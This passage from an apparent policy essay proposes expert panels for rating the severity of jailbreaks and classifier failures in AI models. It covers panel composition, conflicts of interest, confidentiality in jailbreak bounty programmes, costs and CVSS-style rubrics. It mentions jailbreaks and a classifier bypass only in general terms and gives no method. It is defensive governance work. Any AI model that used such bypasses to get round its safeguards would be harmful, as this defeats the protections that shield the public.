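Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels, each with its own seed questions, when a problem covers several fields. Red-teamers could then estimate how often the classifier's failure let a request through, and crime investigators could estimate how many attackers noticed. The organisers would need about 30 seed questions, with at least 15 for each group. Someone would also have to judge whether the two quantities rise and fall together, for example because a technique that gives more help attracts more criminals.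 Good scores on ordinary seed questions may not identify the right person for that. In two studies cited by Hanea and Nane, experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

### Who could serve

Few people know both how classifiers fail and how criminals work, and many of those who do may not take part, as SaferAI found when it recruited its ransomware panel.

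Small panels also make the result depend on who is on them. Suppose a fifth of all qualified experts share Expert E's view. A panel of five would include none of them about a third of the time, and its arithmetic mean would then be around 0.1 instead of 4 or more. With 15 members, the chance of including none of them falls to about 4%.

The people who know most about a developer's safeguards tend to work for it, have worked for it or test its models for a fee. Hanea and Nane describe consent forms on which experts disclose conflicts of interest, but the organisers must still decide which conflicts disqualify someone, and that decision can change the rating. Without Expert E, the arithmetic mean in the example falls from 4.1 to 0.11, which lowers the rating from high to medium. The rating based on the geometric mean falls from medium to low. If the organisers set the rules on conflicts after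 the experts had answered, the developer would have a strong incentive to look for grounds to exclude E.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) faced questions about its independence in November 2026. It formed to assess advances in code-breaking, amid rumours that AI companies had made some. Its 21 listed members serve in a personal capacity, and most are academics, with a few in industry. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group and then had to clarify that it was not an Anthropic group. CIRG did not explain on its website how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. None of this shows bias, but a severity panel that had not settled these points would give anyone who disputed its rating an easy objection.

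### Secrecy and speed

CIRG's first case was a set of results about lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic gave several members the results on November 16, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on November 30. Two weeks is fast for a newly formed group, but its members were assessing mathematics they could check and did not have to guess how many criminals would act on the results.

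The group calculated that the new attack needs far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the current US standards. It gave its forecast in words, calling it "reasonable to expect" that the attack would improve soon. That could mean 60% or 95%, and the group gave no probability that improvements would break the standards.

Anthropic chose to show those results to outsiders, but other findings are more sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. An outside panel could rate such a finding only if the companies and the government agreed to share it.

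Contracts can keep jailbreaks from a panel too. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that Anthropic's reward programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are fixed. The confidentiality terms of OpenAI's programme cover all prompts, outputs and findings, while Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks requires no confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected developers, and a severity panel would need one as well. The developers' own channel for exchanging jailbreaks could not replace such an exception, because the pilot includes only six companies, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, according to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for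 Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

Splitting the question into parts would reduce the need for secrecy, because only the red-teamers would have to see the bypass itself. A crime investigator can estimate how many groups would use it from what it unlocks, how much skill it takes and how widely it has spread.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines lead to premature and unreliable reports if they assume that someone has already assessed the full impact. The forum represents the companies that would have to meet the deadlines, but its point also applies to panels. In the invented case, the log search might take two weeks, so the panel could publish provisional probabilities after two days and revise them when the search is done, provided that nobody treats the first set as final.

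### Three ways to use a panel

Convening a full panel for every finding would be the most thorough option. At an assumed $300 an hour, 12 experts working two eight-hour days would cost about $58,000, before any payment to the organisers. FAR.AI alone found hundreds of jailbreaks in two models. Rating 200 of them this way would cost about $11.5 million and require 38,400 hours of expert time, or a year of full-time work for roughly 19 people. Much of that would be wasted, since many jailbreaks are variants of one another and most ratings wouldn't change what the developer does. Colson and Cooke make the same point about elicitation in general, citing advice that measuring uncertainty may not be worthwhile if it has little effect on the decision.

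A standing panel for disputed cases would need far less time, because its members could sign confidentiality agreements, declare conflicts of interest and answer seed questions before any dispute arose. The organisers would call them in when, for example, a government proposed to restrict a model, or the developer's and researcher's ratings were two or more bands apart. The panel would therefore meet if the developer rated the classifier failure low and the researcher rated it high.

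The drawback is that people can only dispute ratings of findings they know about. Developers grade most findings themselves, and a researcher bound by confidentiality can't take a complaint to outsiders. A standing panel should therefore also review a random sample of undisputed ratings. If it put eight out of ten sampled findings in a higher band than the developer had, that would be a strong sign of under-grading.

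A panel could also meet a few times a year to set the values in a rubric, which other people would then apply within hours. A point would no longer have to count the same on every axis. Suppose the panel estimates that a finding scoring 1 on all four of Anthropic's axes leads to 0.01 extra attacks in 30 days, and that each further point multiplies this number by 5 on capability gain and by 3 on any other axis. If the classifier failure scores 2 on capability gain, 2 on ease of weaponization and 1 on the other two, the result is 0.01 × 5 × 3, or 0.15 extra attacks, which is medium.

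Software security has tried something similar with version 4 of CVSS, which allows about 15 million combinations of answers. Its designers grouped the combinations into 270 sets, asked experts to compare examples from the sets, and used the comparisons to order the sets from least to most severe, according to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). Experts find it easier to compare examples than to give absolute numbers, but comparisons produce only a ranking. An AI panel would also have to estimate how many times worse one finding is than another. Otherwise, it could not use the rubric to tell when a finding passes 1 expected attack.

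Values set by experts can also be hard to check against anything except more expert opinion. In 2022, the US standards agency NIST tested the scoring formula of an earlier version of CVSS and found that it represented the knowledge of CVSS's maintainers. This shows that the formula worked as intended, but not that higher scores went with more harm.

The values would also go out of date. If the panel met only once a year, graders could be using values that predate a change as large as the one between the two systems in AISI's comparison. So the panel should also meet whenever a major release changes what attackers can get elsewhere.

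For most findings, a rubric with values set by a panel is the only one of these options that is fast and cheap enough. The standing panel could then handle disputes and use its random sample to check the rubric. If the panel kept rating findings with a high capability gain one band higher than the rubric did, the organisers would know to reconsider the multiplier for capability gain.
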